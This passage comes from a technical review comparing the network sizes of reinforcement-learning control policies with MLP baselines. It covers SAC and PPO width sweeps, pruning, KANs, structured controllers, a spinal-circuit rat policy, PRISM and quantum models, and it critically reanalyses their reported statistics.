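The width-32 actor has 1,830 parameters, compared with 71,942 for SAC's published actor. SAC's return fell by 17% with the smaller actor, but the search counted this as a success because the target was only 10,000, compared with the published network's 11,555, and returns up to 10% below the target were accepted. In this study, a "comparable return" can therefore be lower by a margin that would decide many published comparisons.

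For all four algorithms, the binary search stopped at a width of 32. It could only stop there after rejecting the next smaller size, so an MLP-16, with 662 parameters, must have missed the target with every algorithm. The matched baseline, an MLP-18 with 780 parameters, is only slightly larger, so a new policy that beats it on HalfCheetah is probably beating a network that has already lost some of its return.

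The limit differs between tasks. On Ant, PPO scored 3,724 with hidden layers of 8 units in both the actor and critic, against 3,735 with 64 units. The 8-unit actor has 1,040 parameters, 9% of the MLP-64's 11,848 in the same version of Ant. Matching the MLP-64 on Ant is therefore little evidence that a small policy's structure helps, because a small plain network matches it too. SAC needed at least 64 units on the same task.

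All these minimum sizes come from a noisy search. A few lucky or unlucky seeds can make a size look sufficient or too small, so the exact widths would probably shift with six new seeds.

### Why small actors lose return in other experiments

Mastikhina and colleagues shrank only SAC's actor, cutting its layers from 256 units to 128, 32 or 8, and ran ten seeds per size on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Return fell on every task they show, and the critics also overfitted. They measured overfitting by dividing the critic's prediction error on held-out experience, collected by a separate full-size agent, by its error on its own training experience. This ratio rose as the actor shrank.

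A further experiment supports their explanation that small actors mainly lack good experience, not capacity. When they trained the width-8 actor on experience that a full-size actor had collected, its return generally rose with the share of training that used this experience. It could represent a better policy than it found for itself. (Using the full-size actor's experience for the whole of training sometimes hurt, possibly because an agent learns poorly when it never sees the results of its own actions.)

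To remedy this, they replaced the lower of SAC's two critic estimates with the mean or the maximum. On the fast hopping task, small actors trained this way sometimes outperformed the full-size actor trained with the usual rule. The researchers also tried five ways of regularising the critic, including weight decay, normalisation and resetting its output layer every 50,000 steps. Many of these also raised the critics' estimates but improved the return little. The benefit of using the mean or maximum was smaller for agents that learn from images, even with 20 seeds for the reduced actors.

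The two studies conflict less than their abstracts suggest, because they judge small actors by different standards. *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* counts an actor as successful if it comes close enough to a target, and the minimum width depends on the task. SAC needed 4 units per layer for balancing a pendulum, 16 for reaching with an arm, 32 for HalfCheetah and 64 for Ant. Mastikhina and colleagues report how much performance actors of fixed sizes lose relative to the full actor. SAC's 17% loss on HalfCheetah would count as success by the first standard and as degradation by the second.

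The tasks differ too. In the Control Suite's Hopper, for example, the agent gets little reward until it finds the right movement, so poor exploration hurts returns there. The algorithm also matters, since PPO trains one critic and takes no minimum, so it can't have this fault.

Both studies point to the critic, so a shrunk SAC baseline could be checked with five extra runs per task that use the mean of the two critics instead of the minimum. These runs would show how much of the baseline's poor score comes from taking the minimum.

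### Doubling PPO's width in 2026

Peng and colleagues ran the clearest recent test of an enlarged baseline. Their new method used hidden layers of 128 units, so they trained PPO with 128 units as well as its default of 64 to find out whether width alone could explain their gains. They used ten seeds and a million steps on each of eight MuJoCo tasks. On HalfCheetah, doubling the width increases the actor's parameter count from 5,702 to 19,590.

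The first three columns below come from that test. The last column shows PPO with every shared setting matched to the new method: 128 units, the lower learning rate, a higher limit on gradient size (3.0 instead of 0.5), and a slightly different weighting between observed rewards and the critic's estimates. The ± values are standard deviations.

| Task | 64 units, rate 0.0003 | 128 units, rate 0.0003 | 128 units, rate 0.0002 | All settings matched |
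|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1855 ± 519 | 1260 ± 441 | 1537 ± 757 | 1953 ± 372 |
| HalfCheetah | 1884 ± 78 | 1940 ± 69 | 2190 ± 1059 | 1864 ± 78 |
| Hopper | 2588 ± 831 | 2154 ± 719 | 2363 ± 464 | 2333 ± 590 |
| Humanoid | 1100 ± 388 | 1187 ± 529 | 1573 ± 901 | 2370 ± 976 |
| HumanoidStandup | 158,572 ± 12,341 | 161,394 ± 6,265 | 159,009 ± 8,458 | 170,412 ± 8,967 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 953 ± 150 | 997 ± 8 | 989 ± 36 |
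| Pusher | −36.2 ± 2.0 | −36.2 ± 2.1 | −36.5 ± 2.4 | −33.5 ± 2.2 |
| Walker2d | 3450 ± 475 | 3262 ± 951 | 3812 ± 675 | 3626 ± 604 |

At the default learning rate, the wider PPO policy had a lower mean return than the default on Ant, Hopper, InvertedPendulum and Walker2d, a higher one on three tasks, and tied on Pusher. Only the drop on Ant is significant by itself, and it is not significant after correcting for eight tests. None of these drops resembles the 2017 collapse, but the policy that collapsed was 25 times as large as the default, compared with three to four times here.

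Lowering the learning rate by a third recovered about half of the loss on Ant and Hopper, nearly all of it on InvertedPendulum, and more than all of it on Walker2d. This is consistent with the mechanism behind the 2017 collapse. By the same rough estimate, doubling the width doubles the shift in the mean action per update, and cutting the learning rate by a third still leaves that shift at 1.33 times its original size. However, the recovery is within the noise. On Ant, the two wide versions differ by 277 points, with a standard error of 277.

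On HalfCheetah, the wide PPO at the lower rate has a mean of 2,190 and an SD of 1,059, while the other three versions have SDs below 80. Nine runs near 1,860 and one near 5,200 would give almost exactly these figures. The apparent gain over the MLP-64 would then come from a single seed that escaped a way of moving the others were stuck in.

With all settings matched, PPO had a higher mean than the default on five of the eight tasks. On Humanoid the mean rose from 1,100 to 2,370 ($t = 3.8$), a gain that is significant even after correcting for eight tests. Changing only the width and learning rate had raised it to just 1,573. A wide PPO's performance on Humanoid depends on settings unrelated to its size, and a researcher who had only doubled the width would have concluded that extra capacity was of little use.

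### Networks that gain from size

Some newer networks do perform better when they are larger. They usually differ from a plain MLP in three ways. Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside the network to keep them from growing or shrinking during training. Residual connections let a deep network start out close to a simple one. Sparsity keeps a large share of the weights at zero.

Enlarging only the actor still brings modest gains. *RN-D* (2026) tests actors that choose among discrete action values instead of using a Gaussian. It increases the actor's nominal width from 64 to 512 while keeping PPO's objective, the critic and all other settings fixed. On Humanoid, wider actors learned faster, and most of the benefit came from going from 64 to 128 or 256 units. The final return at 512 units was about the same or slightly lower. On a cube-stacking task with a robot arm, the larger actors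 reached high success rates sooner, but the final rates were comparable. A comparison would therefore favour the wide actor only if it stopped training early.

*Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) tests much larger policies. It uses diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it over several steps. On a set of humanoid tasks, it scaled an actor with normalisation and residual connections up to 106 million parameters without changing the critic or any other setting. The larger actors did not improve returns by much, but they did train, unlike PPO's 126,003-parameter Hopper policy in 2017.

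The critic's size has a stronger effect. *FERPO* (2026) compares two algorithms on a simulated G1, a humanoid robot that has to follow movement commands, with the actor fixed at 512 units. Halving the critic's width from 124 to 62 units cut the mean return from 23.04 to 6.29 for one algorithm and from 22.12 to 4.19 for the other. Each mean comes from only two seeds, but a drop of more than 70% for both algorithms is hard to attribute to chance.

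A larger critic can also make runs more alike. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) compares two-layer critics with 64 and 256 units per layer in a basic actor-critic algorithm, over ten seeds and a range of learning rates. The coefficient of variation (the SD divided by the mean) was lower with the larger critic at every learning rate and for every type of policy tested. The number of runs needed to detect a given percentage gain grows with the square of this coefficient, so if a wider critic halved it, five runs would be enough where twenty were needed before.

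However, plain critics do not scale indefinitely. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares six critic designs on two hard tasks, in which a simulated dog and a simulated humanoid learn to run. At about 3 million parameters, the designs performed fairly similarly. At 33 million and 139 million, most got much worse when all their weights were active, and the four without residual connections sometimes collapsed. The most stable combination was the residual designs with dynamic sparse training, which keeps most weights at zero and changes which ones are active during training.

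Fixing some weights at zero from the start can also help. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) widens both actor and critic on Ant and Walker2d and reports that networks with these fixed zeros gain from the extra width. On Atari games, networks three times the default width generally did better with 40% or 80% of their weights removed than with none. Tripling the width multiplies the weights between hidden layers by nine, and removing 80% of them leaves 1.8 times the original number. Much of the apparent gain from tripling the width therefore comes with less than twice the parameters, and a baseline matched on width would not be matched on parameter count.

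Simply widening the network can also help when the agent can observe less of the task. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* reports steady but diminishing gains from wider networks on a version of Walker in which the agent observes only velocities.

Given these results, the MLP-64 is still a reasonable baseline for PPO with default settings on the standard MuJoCo tasks, because researchers have adjusted those settings around it for years. It is a weak stand-in for ordinary networks in general. SAC usually uses a width of 256, and a 64-unit critic may be too small for a hard task regardless of the actor. When a new policy is trained with a wide, normalised critic and its baseline with a 64-unit one, the critic could account for the whole difference between them.

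A size label such as MLP-64 can refer to several different networks. Henderson and colleagues changed the MLP-64's activation function from tanh to ReLU, which left the parameter count unchanged. With TRPO on HalfCheetah, this raised the return from 1939 ± 140 to 3041 ± 161, a larger difference than any change of policy size produced for TRPO in the same experiments.

### Removing 90% of the weights

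Pruning is another way to study how many parameters a policy needs. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) pruned PPO agents whose actor and critic had two layers of 64 units, using four PyBullet tasks with ten runs each. They trained the agent, deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained again. Ten rounds of this leave $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the weights.

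Agents on three of the tasks could still match the full network with about a tenth of the weights left. Some pruning even improved returns at first. The procedure also disconnected some inputs entirely. Walker2d reached full performance with 11 of its 22 inputs, while Ant needed 22 of 28. An MLP-64 has 6,022 parameters on PyBullet's Walker2d, so the pruned actor has roughly 600 if the deletions fall evenly on actor and critic, fewer than the 764 of the small structured policy on MuJoCo's HalfCheetah.

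Performance depended on which connections survived pruning. Shuffling the initial values of the surviving weights made little difference, but agents with the same number of connections in other places declined much earlier. A pruned MLP may therefore be a far stronger baseline than a small dense one with the same number of parameters. Producing it also takes more computation, because the network has to be trained ten times to find out which connections to keep. The reported scores are somewhat high because Vischer and colleagues recorded each run's best checkpoint instead of its final one.

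They also trained pruned networks to imitate an expert policy that had already learned the task. These networks kept their performance with even fewer weights than the agents that learned by trial and error. The small network could therefore represent good behaviour in cases where it could not learn it by trial and error, as Mastikhina and colleagues also found for their width-8 actor. When a new policy beats an MLP of the same size, the result may show only that the new design is easier to train at that size, not that it can represent anything the MLP can't.

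### Policies with a few dozen parameters

Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, tested the smallest plain MLPs of all, with two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units each. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone in PyBullet to a given point by setting the thrust of its four rotors. The drone policies take 12 observation values and have between 44 and 1,604 parameters.

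They scored each policy by a safety check instead of its mean return. The check simulates many starting points and disturbances, and a policy passes if, with 99% confidence, it breaks a safety limit or misses its guaranteed return in at most 1% of cases. For the policies trained with a version of SAC, only the safety limits counted. The table shows how many of the five sizes passed.

| Task and control rate | SAC-based training | Evolution strategy | SAC-based, with linear controller | Evolution strategy, with linear controller |
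|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 50 per second | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Pole, 100 per second | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Drone, 50 per second | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Drone, 100 per second | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

An MLP with 8 units per layer (212 parameters) could fly the simulated drone when trained with an evolution strategy, but the same network failed the check when trained with SAC. The minimum size of a policy therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the task, so a size sweep with one algorithm can't establish how small a policy could be.

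The experiment can't show that SAC failed because the networks were small, since it didn't test wider SAC policies than 32 units, which might have passed. The two methods also used very different amounts of computation. SAC trained for a million steps in about three hours on one processor core, while the evolution strategy ran on up to 1,000 cores and sometimes needed more than ten hours for the drone.

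Adding a fixed linear controller to the MLP let even the 44-parameter drone network pass in simulation. On the physical drone, that combination crashed at both control rates, while the plain MLP completed its course. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which they designed from an approximate model of the drone.

Larger networks were not better for the evolution strategy either. Among the drone policies that passed, the wider ones tended to be safe over a smaller range of starting conditions. Random perturbations give a less accurate direction for each update as the number of weights grows. For this kind of training, enlarging a baseline to match a bigger policy can make the baseline perform worse, and shrinking a baseline can improve its performance.

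## Published comparisons of policy architectures

Resizing an ordinary MLP can change its return, so the result of an architecture comparison depends partly on the size of the baseline MLP. Most of the comparisons below use an MLP of a standard size. Some add a baseline close to the new policy's size, an enlarged baseline or a sweep over several sizes. The number of runs per network ranges from one to 100.

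### A linear controller beside a small MLP

The Structured Control Net of Srouji and colleagues adds the output of a linear controller to the output of a small MLP. For an observation $s$, the action is

$$a = \text{MLP}(s) + Ks + b,$$

where the matrix $K$ holds one weight for each pair of observation and motor, and $b$ holds one bias per motor. The form comes from control engineering. A conventional controller that follows a planned path $s^d$ uses a nonlinear term for the overall movement and a linear term, $K(s - s^d)$, to correct small deviations from the plan. Moving $-Ks^d$ into the nonlinear term leaves the sum above, so the MLP would have to learn the plan implicitly.

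The small MLP has two hidden layers of 16 units for PPO and ACKTR, but only one for the evolution strategy. Srouji and colleagues trained each policy for two million steps with each of seeds 1 to 5, and compared it with the MLP-64 on MuJoCo and Roboschool tasks. The table gives parameter counts for the usual MuJoCo locomotion tasks in the versions of the time, when Ant had 111 observation dimensions and Humanoid 376.

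| Task | New policy, evolution strategy | New policy, PPO | MLP-16 | MLP-64 | Evolution-strategy policy as share of MLP-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 194 | 466 | 450 | 4,866 | 4% |
| Hopper | 276 | 548 | 515 | 5,123 | 5% |
| HalfCheetah, Walker2d | 492 | 764 | 662 | 5,702 | 9% |
| Ant | 2,816 | 3,088 | 2,200 | 11,848 | 24% |
| Humanoid | 12,713 | 12,985 | 6,593 | 29,393 | 43% |

The last column averages 15.6% over the six tasks, the figure Srouji and colleagues report. The PPO version averages about 20%. Neither version is very small on Humanoid, because the linear controller alone has 6,409 parameters.

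On most tasks, the new policy learned about as well as the MLP-64 or better. Its return averaged over all of training, a measure that rewards fast learning as well as a high final score, was 17.5% higher with the evolution strategy and 13.2% higher with PPO. The results suggest that someone using the MLP-64 at default settings could switch to a much smaller policy without an obvious loss.

These comparisons don't show that the linear controller is the reason for the difference in returns, especially with the evolution strategy, which can favour smaller networks whatever their structure. On HalfCheetah, a plain MLP with one hidden layer of 20 units would have been a suitable control, because it has 486 parameters, almost the same as the new policy's 492.

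### Taking the linear controller away

For PPO, Srouji and colleagues came close to a matched-size baseline by training the width-16 MLP without the linear controller, and the linear controller without the MLP. In learning curves averaged over the runs, the combined policy beat both by a wide margin on most tasks.

The linear controller adds 33 weights to the MLP-16 on Hopper (6%) and 102 on HalfCheetah (15%). So few extra parameters are unlikely to explain a wide margin, which makes the comparison with the MLP-16 good evidence that the structure helps on these tasks. On Humanoid, the combined policy is about twice the size of the MLP-16, so a win there could come from size.

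The MLP-16 is also a weak baseline. In the size search of *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor*, PPO at width 16 missed its target on HalfCheetah. The ablation therefore shows that a linear path improves a very small MLP, but not that it has an advantage over MLPs in general.

Srouji and colleagues also tested the linear and MLP halves of trained policies separately. With PPO, the linear half earned 65% of the return of a linear policy trained alone, averaged over the MuJoCo tasks. The MLP half earned only about 8% of the return of an MLP trained alone. Adding together a linear policy and an MLP that had been trained separately gave 21% of the return of the jointly trained policy. The evolution strategy gave similar figures (68%, 9% and 18%). The two halves evidently learn to depend on each other, so the benefit comes from training them jointly.

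### The best of five widths

The fairest test in Srouji and colleagues' study is a sweep of five network widths. They trained every network with PPO and compared the best structured policy with the best MLP on each of twelve tasks. Both architectures were tried at five widths per task, so the bias from picking the best result should mostly cancel.

The structured policy has the higher final return, averaged over the last 100 episodes, on seven tasks, and the MLP on five. The structured policy has the higher average return over training on nine tasks, and the MLP on three. If the architectures were equally good, the structured policy would lead on at least seven of the twelve tasks 39% of the time, and on at least nine tasks 7% of the time.

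The structured policy's mean gain of 19% over the twelve tasks comes from three of them, where its final return is 2,027 against 1,411, 1,547 against 774, and 2,222 against 1,078. On the other nine tasks its final return is on average 2% lower. The median gain over all twelve is 4%.

The published table has no standard deviations (SDs), so the two biggest wins, of 773 and 1,144 points, can't be tested directly. With five runs per policy, a gap must be at least about 1.46 SDs to be significant, so these gaps would be significant if the SDs were below about 530 and 780 respectively. After a correction for twelve tests, the limits fall to about 310 and 460, or roughly 40% of the MLP's mean return. In the experiments of Henderson and colleagues, PPO's SD on HalfCheetah was about a third of its mean, so these two wins are probably real.

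The evidence supports a large advantage for Srouji and colleagues' structured policy on two or three tasks and no general advantage on the rest. This is weaker than their conclusion that the policy performs as well as or better than the best MLP. The MLP's final return is higher on five tasks, and on two of these the structured policy is 16% and 26% behind. Anyone who dismisses these losses as noise must also dismiss wins of the same size.

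The remaining experiments use weaker designs. In two simulated driving tasks, merging and turning left across traffic, the structured policy scored higher than the MLP-64 in all four comparisons, for example 138 against 102, but both policies always scored above 50, which counts as solving the task. On 60 Atari games, with three runs each, a structured policy with a hidden layer of 8 units beat a standard policy with a layer of 512 units on final reward in 35 games. If the two policies were equally good, the smaller one would win at least 35 games about 12% of the time, and the researchers also counted similar scores as wins for the smaller network.

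A variant for walking replaces the MLP with a sum of 16 sine waves per motor, and the evolution strategy learns their amplitudes, frequencies and phases. The variant has 396 parameters on HalfCheetah, and it learned faster than both the structured policy and the MLP-64 on the walking tasks shown. The sine waves depend on elapsed time, which the standard observations leave out, so part of the gain may come from this extra input. A fair MLP baseline would need it as well.

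### Forty example states in place of a network

Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, wanted a policy that a person could read. Theirs stores a short list of example states, each paired with an action, and blends the actions according to how close the robot's current state is to each example. For $K$ examples $s_i$ with actions $a_i$ and importance weights $c_i$, the mean action is

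$$\mu(s) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i\,\varphi_i(s)\,a_i}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i\,\varphi_i(s)}, \qquad \varphi_i(s) = e^{-\tau \lVert s - s_i \rVert^2}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for a default action of zero, which the policy approaches when the current state is far from every example. The examples must be states the robot visited, so a person can look at them.

On PyBullet's Ant, each example has 28 parameters for the state, 8 for the action and 1 for its weight, and the policy has 8 more for the spread of its random actions. Akrour and colleagues report totals of 378, 748 and 1,488 parameters for policies with 10, 20 and 40 examples, compared with 6,544 for their MLP-64 and 232 for their linear policy.

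These totals include the example states, which the algorithm chooses by searching through recorded states. Gradient updates change only the spread and 9 numbers per example, so the policy with 40 examples has 368 gradient-trained parameters. Its example states add 1,120 numbers, and a robot would have to store all 1,488.

The study ran each policy 25 times, which is unusually many, and showed 95% confidence intervals on the learning curves. With 25 runs per policy, a comparison has 80% power to detect a gap of about 0.8 SDs, compared with 2 SDs for five runs. The baselines were an MLP-64 trained with PPO, the same network trained with TRPO, and a linear policy trained with TRPO. The policies were compared on four PyBullet locomotion tasks and three easier tasks.

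With the longest lists of examples, the new policy beat PPO on five of the seven tasks but TRPO on only two. It did best on Ant, where it learned to walk with as few as 10 examples and clearly beat the baselines with 40. On Walker2d, it learned to stay upright but never to walk. With the short lists that people found easiest to inspect, both neural baselines beat it on every task. Akrour and colleagues describe this lower performance as a trade-off for a readable policy.

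The list of examples did much better than the linear policy, the simplest readable alternative. The comparison can't show that the list uses its parameters better than an MLP, because every MLP tested had at least 6,544 parameters. On Ant, an MLP with about as many parameters as the list would have 8 units per layer for the shortest list and 24 for the longest. Such a baseline might do well, since PPO with 8 units per layer came within 1% of the MLP-64 on MuJoCo's Ant in *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor*.

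The new policy also came with its own training algorithm, which alternates gradient updates with swaps of example states. Like TRPO, this algorithm limits how far each update can move the policy, but the two are not the same, so a difference in return could come from either the policy or the algorithm.

### Learned curves in place of weights

Each connection in an MLP multiplies a signal by one number, whereas each connection in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) passes the signal through its own learned curve, and the next unit adds up the results. The curves are splines, which are smooth functions made of polynomial pieces, and each has several parameters. Supporters argue that KANs need fewer connections because each one can represent a more complex function.

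*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Kich, Bottega and colleagues, 2024) tested KANs with PPO on six Gymnasium MuJoCo tasks, using five seeds and a million steps. The KAN actor has no hidden layers, so each motor's command is a sum of separate curves, one for each observation, and the effect of one joint's angle can't depend on the angle of another. The actor has five parameters for each pair of observation and motor, which gives 5 × 17 × 6 = 510 on HalfCheetah.

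They compared this actor with the MLP-64 and with an MLP with a single hidden layer of 64 units. All three used an MLP-64 critic. The table gives the mean return over 100 evaluation episodes per run, with the actor's parameter count in brackets. In Pusher, a robot arm pushes an object to a target, and returns are negative.

| Task | KAN actor | MLP, one hidden layer | MLP-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,644 (510) | 1,791 (1,542) | 1,803 (5,702) |
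| Hopper | 2,031 (165) | 1,918 (963) | 1,897 (5,123) |
| InvertedPendulum | 818 (20) | 861 (385) | 694 (4,545) |
| Pusher | −52 (805) | −47 (1,991) | −39 (6,151) |
| Swimmer | 94 (80) | 82 (706) | 102 (4,866) |
| Walker2d | 889 (510) | 2,593 (1,542) | 3,439 (5,702) |

The KAN leads the MLP-64 on three tasks and trails it on three. Kich and colleagues report six-task averages of 1,540 for the KAN and 1,482 for the MLP-64, but the scores in their own table average 1,071 and 1,316, which puts the MLP-64 ahead. Neither pair of averages is very meaningful, because the tasks have different scales and Walker2d dominates the total.

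Without a measure of spread, only the largest gap is easy to judge. The MLP-64 leads by 2,550 points on Walker2d, which would be significant unless the SDs were above about 1,700, and the SD on Walker2d in the PPO experiments of Peng and colleagues was 475. The KAN's lead of 841 points on HalfCheetah would be significant only if the SDs were below about 580.

The KAN's lead on InvertedPendulum may reflect a poor baseline. Kich and colleagues' MLP-64 averaged 694, while Peng and colleagues' PPO policy with the same network size reached the maximum of 1,000 in all ten runs. Kich and colleagues also chose the KAN's shape in preliminary tests but kept the MLP at its default settings.

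The one-layer MLP only partly controls for size, because it still has three times as many parameters as the KAN on HalfCheetah. An MLP with a single hidden layer of 21 units would match the KAN exactly on that task, at 24 × 21 + 6 = 510 parameters. Comparing the two would show whether curves or ordinary hidden units perform better with the same number of parameters.

The reduction in parameters also depends on whether the critic is counted. The KAN actor averages 348 parameters, 6.5% of the MLP-64 actor's 5,348. With the critics included, the totals are 5,490 and 10,490, a ratio of 52%. Using a KAN for the critic as well cuts the total to 415, but the return was lower than with the MLP critic on five of the six tasks.

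Kich and colleagues found that the KAN, with an eleventh of the MLP-64's parameters, took about nine times as long to run 1,000 steps of HalfCheetah (3.39 seconds against 0.37). They attribute the difference to the computation needed to evaluate splines and to the lack of optimised software for them.

Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, studied how quickly KANs learn. They also used PPO, but on five of Gymnasium's Classic Control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, which have only a few observations each. They trained 12 KAN variants and 10 MLP variants with ten seeds each, and replaced both the actor and the critic.

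The KANs' average lead peaked at 41.6% after 2,250 episodes and shrank to 7.5% by the final checkpoint. KANs reached similar performance with about 40% fewer samples. Adding random noise to the training rewards did not change the overall pattern. KANs seem to learn small, smooth tasks faster but end up at about the same level.

The 41.6% figure is the largest gap on the curve, so it partly reflects the choice of checkpoint. It is also an average of percentages over tasks, some with negative returns, and such percentages depend heavily on the reference score.

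Riehl and colleagues say they matched the networks by parameter count, and describe them by the shapes of their hidden layers. Counting a minimum of eight spline parameters per connection, the KAN actors for the cart and pole have 96 to 2,816 parameters, and the MLP actors have 114 to 4,610. The ranges overlap well, but the shapes don't form matched pairs, so the study is more useful as a comparison of two network families than as a comparison at equal size. It also doesn't show whether the early lead would appear on MuJoCo locomotion, where Kich and colleagues found mixed results.

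### A spinal circuit with a fiftieth of the parameters

The largest difference in size comes from neuroscience. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a policy from what biologists know about the mammalian spinal cord and used it to control a simulated rat in MuJoCo. One part of the policy produces a rhythm for each leg, another passes on feedback from the joints and paws, and a third turns the rhythm into commands for 31 joint movements.

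The circuit policy of Bhattasali and colleagues has between 2,133 and 2,238 trained parameters, depending on how its outputs drive the joints, plus 35 fixed parameters. The MLP baselines have two hidden layers of 256 units and 100,127 or 108,094 parameters, about 50 times as many. Bhattasali and colleagues trained the circuit and one set of MLPs with augmented random search, the simplified evolution strategy of Mania and colleagues, and trained another set of MLPs with PPO.

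How the circuit compared with the baselines depended on the joint control method. When the policy set a target position for each joint, the MLP trained with PPO eventually scored slightly higher than the circuit. When the policy controlled a pair of opposing springs at each joint, like muscles, the circuit scored highest and the PPO-trained MLP slowly reached a similar level. The MLP trained with random search ended below the circuit in both cases. Both kinds of MLP moved unnaturally and kept stepping when the target speed was zero, while the circuit stood still and changed from walking to trotting to bounding as the speed rose.

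The circuit's scores come from three seeds and each MLP's from only one, so the spread of each MLP's scores can't be measured. If an MLP's runs varied as much as the circuit's, its one score would have to lie about five standard deviations from the circuit's mean for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Small differences in final return are therefore not enough to rank the architectures. There were few runs because each took about 36 hours on a GPU. Two more runs for each of the four MLP baselines would have added 288 GPU-hours to the study's 684.

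Bhattasali and colleagues argue that the MLP trained by random search isolates the effect of architecture because it shares the circuit's training method, but the MLP is also much larger. Each update tested 1,024 perturbed copies of the network, about one for every two parameters of the circuit and one for every hundred of the MLP, so random search may have been too imprecise for the larger network. With the muscle-like control, a plain MLP of width 12 has 2,198 parameters, close to the circuit's 2,221, and would have separated the effect of architecture from that of size.

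The parameter count also leaves out much of the prior knowledge built into the circuit. The researchers tuned its rhythm generator by hand until it produced the right sequence of gaits, fixed the signs of many connections, and set the initial weights so that the right joints bend at the right phase of a step. These choices are central to the design, but they mean that the comparison measures the combined effect of biological knowledge and network structure.

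### A larger policy against an enlarged MLP

Lee and Yu compared PRISM, which multiplies learned features of the observation with each other, against a control, an enlarged MLP. In their main experiment, PPO trains a simulated humanoid robot to follow speed commands. The policy takes 15 recent frames of 47 values each as input, 705 numbers in total. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot stayed up for the full 24 seconds, with the SD over five training seeds.

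| Policy | Actor parameters | Actor and critic | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default MLP | 527,244 | 926,105 | 51.0 ± 3.7% |
| Enlarged MLP | 922,092 | 1,320,953 | 52.25 ± 2.9% |
| PRISM | 921,996 | 1,320,857 | 92.5 ± 2.4% |

The 0.926 and 1.321 million parameters in Lee and Yu's main results count the whole agent, not just the actor. They include a critic of 398,849 parameters, which is the same size in all three agents, and 12 parameters for the spread of the actions. The enlarged actor is 75% bigger than the default actor, but the whole agent is only 43% bigger. PRISM and the enlarged MLP are almost the same size by either count, because their actors differ by just 96 parameters.

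Enlarging the MLP raised its survival rate by only 1.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 6. PRISM's survival rate was 40 points higher than the enlarged MLP's, a difference of about 15 SDs (Welch's $t \approx 24$). Five seeds are enough to establish a difference this large. Network size therefore can't explain PRISM's gain under these training settings.

The settings could still matter, since all three policies used the same learning rate. PRISM is also deeper than the MLP and phases in its multiplied features over the first 500 updates, a schedule with no equivalent in the MLP.

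A second experiment by Lee and Yu gives some reason for caution. They trained the same two networks under a separate protocol and tested them for 60 seconds with friction, body weight and loads outside the training range. The enlarged MLP survived 78.3% of the time on average and PRISM 92.3%, a lead of 14 points compared with 40 in the main experiment. The MLP did much better than its earlier 52.25%, even though the trials were longer and the conditions unfamiliar. The protocol turned off sensor noise during testing, which may account for part of the change. These results also come from a single training seed, and the error bars show variation between evaluation seeds.

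PRISM's advantage is smaller on other robots. In a task where a humanoid copies recorded movements, run with one training seed, enlarging the baseline from 32 to 49 million parameters reduced the tracking error from 1.104 to 1.090, while PRISM with 32 million had an error of 1.050. In a robot-arm benchmark with three seeds, a model of 450 million parameters succeeded 62.0 ± 1.7% of the time, a larger control 62.6 ± 3.1% and the PRISM version 63.8 ± 2.6%. The 1.8-point gain over the original model is about one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance.

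### A hundred runs per network

Researchers have also claimed that small quantum circuits can replace much larger neural networks in reinforcement learning. Many of these claims are based on about five runs. Meyer, Ufrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea with 100 runs per configuration.

The quantum model places a circuit with adjustable angles between two small ordinary layers. The researchers simulated it on conventional computers without hardware noise. In the main task, a phone moves among three antennas and the agent must pick the one that will give the phone the strongest signal. The agent learns by double deep Q-learning, in which a single network estimates the value of each choice and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. There is no separate actor, so this network also runs after training.

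The agent has three inputs and three actions, so the MLP formula gives 387, 1,283 and 4,611 parameters for widths of 16, 32 and 64. For the quantum model with 14 qubits (quantum bits), the paper gives a total of 336 parameters in one place and 437 plus 101 in another. These figures can be reconciled if the circuit has 336 parameters and the ordinary layers have 101, for a total of 437. The same calculation gives 313 for the 10-qubit model, which matches the published figure.

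Instead of comparing mean returns, Meyer and colleagues measured how much experience each network needed. They set a performance threshold, such as 95% of the best possible signal, and a required share of runs $\delta$. At each point in training they computed the share $\hat{P}_t$ of the 100 runs that were above the threshold. Their measure, the sample complexity, is

$$\hat{S} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{P}_t < \delta],$$

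the amount of training during which too few runs met the standard. Occasional failures count directly in this measure.

They call a difference significant if the ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the two estimates don't overlap. For normally distributed estimates, this is about as strict as a test at the 2% level. They compute the ranges by resampling whole runs, not single points on the learning curves. They say that one network outperforms another if it is significantly better for at least one combination of threshold and $\delta$ and not significantly worse for any.

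The 14-qubit quantum model needed significantly less experience than the similarly sized 387-parameter MLP, and was slightly better than the 1,283-parameter MLP in most settings. The 4,611-parameter MLP needed the least experience, but its lead over the quantum model was not significant. The quantum model's advantage therefore depended on the size of the MLP it was compared with.

In the same sweep, the MLPs stopped improving at a width of 64, while the quantum models were still improving at 14 qubits, the largest size that the researchers could feasibly simulate 100 times. Whether larger circuits would overtake the MLPs is unknown. When the researchers tested the ten best policies of each kind on 1,000 new routes, the two kinds received similar signal strength.

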